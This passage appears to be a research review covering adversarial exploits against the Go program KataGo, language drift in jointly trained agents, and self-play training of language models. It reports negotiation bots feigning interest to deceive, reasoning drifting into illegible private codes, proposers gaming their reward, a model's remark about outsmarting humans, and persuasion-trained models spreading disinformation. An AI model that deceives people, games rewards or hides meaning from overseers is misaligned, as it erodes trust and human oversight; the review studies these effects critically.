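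The transformer experiment tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network might judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large ones. Transformers can relate distant points directly, but the one that Tseng and colleagues trained to about the level of top professionals lost to the same kind of ring. They now suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning gives a program little reason to explore positions that both misjudge, though no experiment in the study isolates that cause.

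Finding new attacks takes little computing power compared with the whole of KataGo's training, but in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. Defending against any one known attack is easy, but what KataGo learns about one ring hardly carries over to the next. People, by contrast, find the variants equally simple to handle.

### Would anyone find these exploits in practice?

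An exploit that takes thousands of processor-days to find may never affect ordinary users, and KataGo's history offers some support for this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their study. Unlike a normal opponent, their attacker could query KataGo's network and play unlimited games against it. For people who use KataGo to review ordinary games, average strength may well be what matters.

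Still, the weakness had some precedent in ordinary play. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post about an early version of KataGo, had already listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of Go programs.

Once one attacker has found an exploit, others can use it without repeating the search. A co-author who is an expert Go player studied the attacker's games and learned its strategy. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. The attacker itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either.

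Deployment can also make an attacker's work easier. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training doesn't introduce new faults. An attacker can practise against this frozen model without it changing. How much this matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack and can get a copy of the model or make enough attempts against it. A casual player has little reason to spend months looking for a flaw in a Go program, but someone trying to defraud an automated trader might have enough reason to do so.

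According to a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, either KataGo had one or two errors that more training could remove, or there would always be another exploit. The later repairs look more like the second case, since every repaired network lost to a new attacker. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and each repair made attacking harder. A large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover those variations.

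### Where defences stand in 2026

Those repair results are now more than two years old, and KataGo has changed considerably. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, with ratings based on about two million games. The site cautions that the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. It uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but this is not a substitute for training a new attacker against the newest network.

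In April 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page still described neural networks in Go as relatively weak with very large groups. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says that KataGo's newer transformer design makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is plausible, but AI Sensei sells Go analysis, its claim is about ordinary analysis, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer also had the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues list several approaches still worth trying, including faster ways to generate varied attacks, population methods such as Policy-Space Response Oracles, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning.

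Researchers have also extended adversarial training to other systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists more than a dozen such methods for simulated robots and other agents, including one from 2024 that its developers tested on robot sumo. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, then tested the defender against attacks that adapt to it. In a Llama model, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that writes readable prompts, fell from 42.5% to 9.1%. The success rate of GCG fell less, from 42.8% to 24.4%. The defence mainly targets readable prompts, and GCG is a different kind of attack.

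*GPT-Red* (2026), which trains one language model to attack others, found that the variety of targets matters as well. When only the attacker learned, it became better at beating the defender it trained against but worse against new ones, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths gave it an incentive to find each one's weakness. One demonstration used nine defenders, all frozen.

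## How jointly trained agents drift away from human language

Two agents that start with ordinary English and train only with each other can develop messages that work well between them but that nobody else can understand. Researchers call this language drift. A frozen partner, which does not learn, limits the drift but does not eliminate it, so designers of communication tasks may have good reason to prefer one.

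### Facebook's negotiation bots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook AI Research set out to train agents to bargain with people in English. Two negotiators see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to agree by text message on who gets what. Each has a private list of values that add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Some items are worth something to both sides, so they can't both score 10. At the end, each side separately records the division it thinks they agreed on. Both score 0 if the records conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

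Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied 5,808 dialogues. They reached agreement in about 80% of them and scored 6.0 on average. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the word at position t in a dialogue of length T gets the weight

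γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score, μ is the running average of past scores and γ is 0.95. Words from dialogues that ended above the average become more likely, and later words get more of the credit. Nothing in this weight depends on whether the words are English.

At this stage, the agent trained with a frozen copy of the imitation model because Lewis and colleagues had found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". As a further safeguard, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

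That sentence reports a direct comparison between a learning partner and a fixed one, which is rare in this field. But the paper includes no measurements of the effect, so its size is unknown. The paper also includes no dialogue from the runs that diverged and doesn't specify whether those runs included the supervised updates.

### Why the reward doesn't favour English

Suppose the pool contains one book, two hats and three balls. Agent A is negotiating for all the balls and one hat, which are worth 8 points to it. It could write "I'd like the three balls and one hat" or "ball ball ball hat", using one word per item. If its partner understands both messages, either one leads to the same 8-point deal.

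A partner trained on human dialogues will understand the English sentence more often. Say it gets the English right 90% of the time and the repetition 30% of the time, and that every misunderstanding ends in conflicting records and a score of 0. A's average scores are then:

| Partner | English sentence | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Learning, at first | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Learning, after practice | 7.2 | 7.2 |

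With a frozen partner, the gap of 4.8 points never closes, so training pushes A back towards English whenever it drifts away. A learning partner also gets more reward once it learns what the repetition means, so the gap shrinks as A keeps repeating. Once the gap closes, English is one of many conventions that work equally well, like passing on the left or the right. A small advantage or chance can then decide which one the agents use.

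These numbers are invented, and since the paper prints none of the diverged messages, it is unclear whether Facebook's agents counted in this way.

Facebook's researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and agents that had abandoned English were useless for that. According to the paper, they froze one of the two agents, went on training the other, tested it on people and published their code and data. News stories in the summer of 2017 claimed instead that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. There is no sign that the agents were hiding anything, since their reward did not depend on whether a person could read their messages.

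### What the bots learned from a frozen partner

Agents trained with a frozen partner still behaved in unexpected ways. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent pretended to want items that were worthless to it so that it could later "concede" them. In one dialogue with a person, only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, the agent gave up the books as well, kept the hats and scored the full 10 points.

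The researchers call this learned deception and note that nobody programmed it. A simpler explanation may be that the agent starts by asking for nearly everything, so it often seems to make concessions later. Either way, the agent learned the tactic without a partner that was also learning.

For each message, the agent in that dialogue also drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. The table gives average scores, with the agent's first, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

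| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With look-ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods scored nearly twice as high as the imitation model but barely beat people. It often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model tended to give in, but people often walked away, even though that left them with nothing.

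The paper's claim that reinforcement learning improves on imitation in negotiations with people therefore needs qualification. When the agent that combined reinforcement learning with look-ahead reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model. But it failed to reach a deal so often that its average over all negotiations was 4.6, slightly below the imitation model's 4.7. Look-ahead without reinforcement learning had the highest overall average, at 5.2. Training against a frozen partner kept the agent's English readable, but the agent also learned tactics that work only on a partner who gives in easily.

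Training against a fixed partner with some supervised updates mixed in did not fully preserve the English either. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. In Facebook's experiment, reinforcement learning raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.86. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) repeated the task with different networks, again using a fixed partner and one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates. Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different replies the agent used across the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The agent had learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until the simulated partner agreed.

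### Codes invented from scratch

Agents that start with no language show more clearly what task reward selects for than agents that start with English, as Facebook's did. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave one agent an object with one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes, which makes 64 possible objects. The other agent had to find out two of those attributes, such as colour and shape, by exchanging symbols over two rounds. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and both agents received the same reward.

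When each agent had 64 symbols, the agents learned to play almost perfectly on the objects used in training. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. On objects held back from training, the success rate was only 25.6%, because the agents had no agreed pair of symbols for them.

The researchers then allowed just three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The code was still unreadable, because the meaning of an answer could depend on the round and on the question. Symbols took on consistent meanings only after the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Both agents were learning throughout, so the experiment doesn't compare learning partners with fixed ones, but it does show that a pair can do nearly perfectly on its training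 task without using anything resembling human language.

Invented codes can also be wasteful. In human languages, common words tend to be short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker network to name 1,000 inputs for a listener, using messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common input appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest, yet the speaker gave the most common inputs the longest messages.

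Chaabouni and colleagues found that untrained speakers had no preference for long messages, so they looked to the listener for the cause. Long messages appear to be easier for the listener to tell apart. The speaker also wasn't penalized for length, whereas people have to make an effort to say more. When the researchers added a penalty for long messages, common inputs got shorter ones, as in human languages. The lack of such a penalty may also help explain why agents that drift from English repeat words so much.

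### Measuring the drift

Researchers can measure drift precisely in translation tasks, because each message has a correct English version to compare it with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one agent to translate French captions into English and another to translate that English into German. They then trained the two together, rewarding the first agent based on the probability that the second assigned to the correct German translation, regardless of the quality of the English.

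The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for probable English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both learn, with a further reward for matching the picture | 24.75 | 28.08 |

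When both agents learned without any constraint, the German improved while the English score fell by more than half. One message about an old man looking at a table ended with the word "table" six times and left out "man", yet the second agent correctly wrote "mann" in German. In another run, the first agent used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where a person had written "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have learned the new meaning while training together.

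Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found much the same with a different training method. Joint training raised the German score by 11.32 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. With the first agent frozen, the German score rose by only 5.3 points, so about half of the gain depended on letting that agent learn.

Freezing the speaker prevents drift because its messages can't change. Freezing the listener and letting the speaker learn, as Facebook did, is more informative. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared a frozen listener with one that learned along with the speaker, and tested the results on people. The speaker described one of two pictures, and the listener had to pick the right one. The frozen listener had been trained beforehand on human captions.

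A speaker that began with no English and learned with its listener reached 98% success with that listener. With people it managed 50%, which is chance. For four speakers that began with English, the comparison came out as follows:

| How the speaker learned | People's success after training with a learning listener | People's success after training with a fixed listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reward changes the wording, with a penalty for leaving English | 69% | 75% |
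| Reward and practice on human captions together | 71% | 68% |
| Reward only selects among ready-made captions, first method | 81% | 86% |
| Reward only selects among ready-made captions, second method | 86% | 87% |

The fixed listener gave better results in three of four cases, but the differences are small. If each figure comes from 400 human answers, as those for the learning listener do, chance alone could produce a gap of five or six points fairly often. How the speaker used the reward mattered more than whether its listener was learning. With either listener, the first two speakers did worse with people than a plain captioning model, which reached 78% without any reward.

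Lazaridou and colleagues also found drift that a reader would not notice. They restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was correct English. As they let training change more parts of the two agents, the speaker's success rate rose from 88% to 96% with the jointly trained listener but fell from 92% to 88% with people. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. The agents had apparently come to use the sentence to signal another detail, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image.

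### Penalties for leaving human language

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty when the agent moves away from the model it started as. AlphaStar's penalty for leaving human play served the same purpose. In its common form, training maximises

E[r(m)] − β · E[log π(m | x) − log π₀(m | x)]

where m is the message, x is what the speaker sees, r is the reward, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the original model, which stays frozen. The second average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give every message the same probability and grows when the agent favours messages that the original would rarely have produced. The number β sets how much this counts.

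As long as the partner doesn't change, the best policy under this objective is

π*(m | x) ∝ π₀(m | x) · e^(r(m)/β)

An English sentence and a private code that earn the same reward therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. This removes the indifference that lets agents drift. But suppose the code earns 0.5 more reward, and the original model found English 1,000 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the code's odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so English is still nearly seven times as likely. With β at 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the agent uses the code about 22 times as often as English.

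A larger β keeps the agent's messages closer to human language but also discourages unusual messages that would help with the task. In the picture game, a KL penalty lowered the speaker's success with its own listener from 82% to 79% but raised its success with people from 62% to 69%, which is worthwhile if the agent is meant to talk to people.

The penalty isn't always a cost, even on the task itself. Lee and colleagues used a related formula:

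R = log p_B(German | English message) + β · log p_LM(English message)

Here p_B is the probability that the second agent gives to the correct German, and p_LM is the probability that a separate language model gives to the message. In the results above, the language-model term improved both the English and the German, possibly because it spared the agents from searching through a huge number of useless codes. But it rewards English only for being probable, so a fluent sentence about something else would also score well. The added reward for matching the picture addresses that problem.

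Mixing in supervised training on human text, as Facebook did, involves a similar trade-off. In Lu and colleagues' translation game, giving this training a low weight produced good German but let the English drift. A high weight stopped the drift but left the German score 3.6 points below that of their own method.

Their method, seeded iterated learning, repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
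2. Train the teacher with its partner for a short time, which improves its results but starts to distort its English.
3. Have the student imitate a sample of the teacher's messages for a limited number of updates.

The idea is that a short period of imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's. The German score rose by 12.6 points with no loss in English, so the gain did not require drift. But when the researchers stopped the procedure partway and returned to ordinary joint training, the English began to deteriorate at once. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the same team acknowledged that the method fits human text less well than supervised practice does. But supervised practice can collapse late in training, so they combined the two.

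Training can also keep the reward from affecting the wording at all. The two most successful speakers in the picture game sampled 20 captions from a frozen model and learned only which one to send. For negotiation, Zhao and colleagues had their agent learn a set of abstract actions from human dialogues. The reward then changed how the agent chose among these actions, but not how it turned them into words. Its perplexity rose only from 5.35 to 6.14, and it used 202 different replies, compared with the ordinary agent's 5. It scored slightly lower, at 7.27 compared with 7.61. Such an agent can still give an ordinary sentence a private meaning, as the speaker with the hat did.

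### Drift without a partner

These measurements come from small networks trained between 2017 and 2020. Comparable figures for jointly trained large language models are hard to find, and the recent evidence on drift mostly comes from models trained alone.

Even the older work includes a case of drift without a partner. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to write an assistant's replies in recorded conversations about trains, hotels and similar services. The customer's messages stayed the same whatever the model wrote, and a script checked whether the replies contained the requested information. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, about the same as for human replies. But perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, and the model learned to pass the script's check with strings of placeholders for train numbers, places and days.

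Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied a less obvious form of drift. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Like the English in the translation game, the wording of the reasoning is not directly rewarded.

The experiments trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Some copies of each model learned by reinforcement and others by imitating written solutions. To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller showed parts of the reasoning, without the question, to three other models and had them guess the small model's final answer. For two of the small models, Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow. The gap remained between copies with similar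 accuracy, so it doesn't simply reflect worse mathematics.

The third model, Qwen, showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a task requires behaviour the model doesn't yet have. That is plausible, but three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence.

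Sullivan and Koller describe stranger effects in larger models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. They caution that bilingual people also switch languages, so this may not be drift. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose that found illegible passages in the reasoning of leading models. Removing those passages considerably harmed the results, which suggests that the models were using them.

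Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that writes plain English but becomes more certain of the right answer also counts as drifting. They reply that if a model reasons as people do on a problem people get wrong, and still answers correctly, its words must have changed meaning. But the theorem doesn't establish how much a given limit would lower that reward, and they have not yet tested it in an experiment.

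Copies of Llama trained by reinforcement learning from different random seeds were worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. Each run had apparently developed its own habits, much as jointly trained partners do. A model reasoning alone resembles a jointly trained pair in that it writes the reasoning and then reads it to produce the answer. Every update changes both how the model writes and how it reads, so an unusual phrase can acquire a private meaning without a second agent. If this is part of the cause, having a frozen copy of the original model read the reasoning and give the answer should reduce the drift, much as freezing one negotiator did for Facebook.

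## Self-play training of language models

A language model can train against itself in two ways. Two copies can play a game that one of them wins, or one copy, the proposer, can write problems for another copy, the solver, to answer. Neither method needs people to write the training problems. Both have raised scores on reasoning tests, and training with a partner that keeps learning has mostly produced better results than training with a fixed one. It is less clear that competition causes these improvements.

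### Playing a game with a winner

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had one model play both sides of short text games. Training repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a game and tells each copy of the model which player it is.
2. The copies take turns. Each writes out its reasoning and then a move.
3. At the end, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.
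4. The system makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely, then starts new games with the updated model on both sides.

The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of skill. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the rewards R for each side of each game, and trains on R − b instead of R. If the first player averages 0.4, a win (R = 1) counts as 0.6 for that player and 1.4 for the second player, whose average is −0.4.

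Without this correction, the model's responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it was answering with only "bet", and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, it kept writing out its reasoning and its score rose from 40% to 47%. Like the negotiators that drifted away from English, these players had no direct incentive to keep their text useful for anything but winning.

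### Setting problems for a solver

In proposer–solver training, the proposer writes a problem and the solver attempts it several times. A checker, such as a program that runs the solver's code, marks each attempt. The solver receives a reward for correct answers, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded. The system then updates the proposer and solver and repeats the process.

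The update is often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The policy then changes so as to increase the group's average value of

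min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits this ratio to within ε of 1, so the policy gains nothing by making a good attempt vastly more likely in one step. Many versions also subtract the KL penalty described earlier, which keeps the model close to a frozen original.

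*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The table gives an example with eight attempts, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if not.

| Correct attempts | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
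| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The solver learns nothing when all its attempts at a task receive the same score, because no attempt is better than average. Its update is largest when half the attempts succeed, which is also when the proposer's reward is highest.

### What SPIRAL's players learned

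SPIRAL trained language models on three games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one card from a deck of three. Training lasted 400 updates and included no mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 game records produced by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores.

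| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Surprisingly, training on three parlour games improved the models' results in olympiad mathematics. The smallest Qwen model scored 43.4 after training on poker alone, and adding the other two games raised its score by only about one point. The last two models, which had already had further training before the experiment, gained much less. Both Qwen models scored higher after self-play than after imitation on all eight tests, but Llama scored higher after imitation on two of the mathematics tests.

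Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play. Few other studies have directly compared learning and fixed opponents for language models.

The explanation is less well supported. The learner that trained against Gemini won none of its games at update 16, 37.5% at update 128 and 62.5% at update 384. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as the learner exploiting a static opponent rather than continuing to learn. But a learner that was getting better at the games would show the same rise, and at 62.5% it still had plenty of room to improve. Under self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against its own version from 16 updates earlier. Like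 the flat reward curves in hide-and-seek, this could mean steady progress or none.

The two kinds of training also differed in ways besides whether the opponent learned. Gemini, the fixed opponent, is a different model with its own style, and it won every game early on. In self-play, the learner makes both players' moves and can train on all of them, while against a fixed opponent it makes only one side's moves. A cleaner test would use a frozen copy of the learner from partway through training as the opponent.

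### Absolute Zero and Language Self-Play

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies proposer–solver training to programming puzzles, with one model in both roles. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to do one of three things:

- work out the output from the program and the input (deduction)
- find an input that produces a given output (abduction)
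- write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs (induction)

Before a puzzle enters training, the system checks that the program runs, is safe and gives the same output every time. The last check rules out puzzles like the hidden coin flip described earlier.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a later method from Meta, gives the proposer's reward as one minus the solver's average success rate, so harder puzzles bring a higher reward as long as the solver sometimes gets them right. Liu, Jin and colleagues also reran *Absolute Zero* on four small models, and it raised the models' average test scores by 3.5 to 8.9 points.

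The paper also reports an "uh-oh moment". While proposing a puzzle, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The model's task was to write something hard to solve, so a remark about outsmarting others fits the task, and one such passage is weak evidence of a lasting goal. To attribute it to self-play, researchers would need to know how often the original Llama model writes such things when asked for a difficult puzzle.

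*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to following instructions, a harder setting than puzzles because no program can check exactly whether a piece of advice or a letter is good. It reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved through self-play alone, and by more than models trained on existing data. Meta had already trained the starting model to follow instructions, so part of the improvement may come from using an existing skill more reliably. The SPICE paper lists Language Self-Play among methods that improve at first and then level off or collapse because nothing outside the model corrects them.

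### New strategies and old habits

Most of the strategies these models display already appear in the human writing used to pretrain them. Self-play can still change how often and in what situations a model uses them.

In social-deduction games, players with hidden roles discuss who the impostor is and then vote. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a game modelled on *Among Us* and rewards agents for messages that influence what the other players believe. The agents learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won about twice as often as agents trained by standard reinforcement learning. People play such games in the same way, so the agents probably did not invent accusation but learned to use it when it helped them win.

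The evidence for bluffing is weaker. In one of SPIRAL's poker games, a model with a weak card noted that its opponent had held the king twice, concluded that the opponent either had strong cards or bluffed consistently, and considered betting. The model clearly had the concept of a bluff, but it could have learned it from writing about poker, where the concept is standard. SPIRAL's main results measure wins and test scores, not how often the model bluffed or whether it chose the right times.

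SPIRAL tracks three general habits of reasoning, using GPT-4.1 to classify 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Both techniques are standard in probability textbooks. They became more common in the games during training, so self-play seems to have strengthened them rather than created them.

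Optimising a model to win over an audience can strengthen worse habits. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models in three simulated settings and found that success and misleading claims increased together:

- In marketing, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.
- In elections, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%.
- On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

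This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. An increase of 188.6% means that disinformation nearly tripled, although an increase that large can start from a small number of cases. Exaggeration is also common in human advertising and politics, so it is hardly a new strategy.

El and Zou attribute the change to competition, but their result is stronger evidence about the effects of rewarding approval than about the effects of rivals learning from each other. A single seller with no rivals would also earn more by exaggerating if its customers believed it, and a fixed audience is enough to reward exaggeration.

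### How problem-setting goes wrong

#### Proposers that game their reward

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes a proposer whose problems got worse during training. The proposer worked in Lean, a language for theorem proving in which a program can check every proof. The goal was to solve about 3,300 target theorems, and for each unsolved one the proposer wrote a related but easier problem. After long training, more than 80% of its problems required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10% in the original set. The statements to be proved also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver succeeded on many of these problems, which gave it more training material, but it made less progress on the target theorems.

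The remedy is a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward becomes

(1 − s) × Guide's score

where s is the solver's success rate. The first factor is set to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30%. With the Guide, the problems kept roughly their original length and form. The projected share of theorems that training would eventually solve was 67.1%, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. That is a small difference, since the projections themselves vary by about 1.1 points. The researchers had also refined the Guide's instructions by repeatedly reading bad problems and telling it to mark them down, so the method still relied on human judgement.

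Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) faced a simpler version of the problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. Their proposer writes programs whose output another network has to predict. If its reward depended on difficulty alone, it could increase that reward by adding random bytes, which no network can predict. They instead rewarded it for output that would push the other network further in the direction of its recent learning.

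A solver can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. In one version of the theorem-proving experiment, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt, so it either always succeeded on a problem or always failed. The proposer received no reward in either case and stopped improving.

#### Repetitive problems

Proposers also tend to repeat themselves. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) trained a model to write complete environments as Python programs, including the rules, the possible actions and the scoring. In one run without outside documents, the model produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. By one measure of variety, 100 of that run's environments were equivalent to about 4 different ones. When the proposer read a freshly sampled document before writing each environment, the figure was 68.

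Larger models don't avoid this by themselves. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 instructions each without examples. By the same measure, GPT-5.5's instructions amounted to about 11 distinct kinds and DeepSeek-V4's to 12. Prompting with a whole collection of human-written instructions raised the number to 29.

In SPICE, as in SCOPE, the proposer writes questions from documents. The answer to each question is in the passage the proposer reads, and the solver has to answer without seeing that passage. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to ask about a distant planet with perfect solar eclipses, and the solver had to calculate the distance to the star from the sizes of the star and the moon. The average test score was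 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

#### Shared errors

When no checker is available, some systems treat the solver's most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts make the same mistake and three are right, training rewards the mistake and makes it more common. The proposer can't correct this, because it comes from the same original model as the solver and is likely to share the error. Liu and colleagues report in *SPICE* that the share of correct labels in R-Zero, which labels answers this way, fell from 79% to 63% during training.

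Yoshiyama and colleagues compared majority voting with self-play on programming problems. Voting worked slightly better when the correct solution was the model's most common one. When the correct solution was only the second most common, voting's success dropped sharply, while self-play declined more gradually. In self-play, the proposer first writes a reference program, then derives the problem statement from it and runs the program to get the correct outputs, so the answers don't depend on a vote.

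The other remedies also use something other than the models to decide which answers are correct. Lean checks proofs, Python runs programs, and SPICE takes its answers from documents. None of these guarantees a good problem, because a document can be wrong, the proposer can misread it, and a program can correctly compute the answer to a pointless question.

SPADE goes further than checking answers and tests whether a problem can be taught. The proposer writes a hint for each environment, and its reward depends partly on

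(solver's average score with the hint) − (solver's average score without it)

In one task about audio, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65. A hint can't help with a purely random task unless it gives away the answer, which the instructions forbid. But the proposer could increase the difference a hint makes by moving essential information from the task into the hint. During training, the share of physics environments that stated the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. SPADE interprets this as a sign of harder tasks, which it may be, but this kind of gaming would also produce such a drop. A second part of the reward, which favours environments that the solver wins about half the time, limits this gaming.

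### More practice, better elicitation or competition?

All these gains might have little to do with competition. Almost any further training can make a model follow the required format, reason at greater length and use abilities it already has, which researchers call elicitation.

Several results support this objection. Across six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, SPIRAL's starting model won 18.7% of the time and its best self-play model won 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%. In tic-tac-toe and poker, the starting model did worse than random moves, so it probably often failed to give a legal move. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to make legal moves. On the reasoning tests, imitation training, which involved no opponent, produced more than half of the gain for both Qwen models. Much of the benefit therefore did not require self-play. The comparison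 doesn't show how much of the gain came from skills the models already had, because imitating a larger model can also teach new ones.

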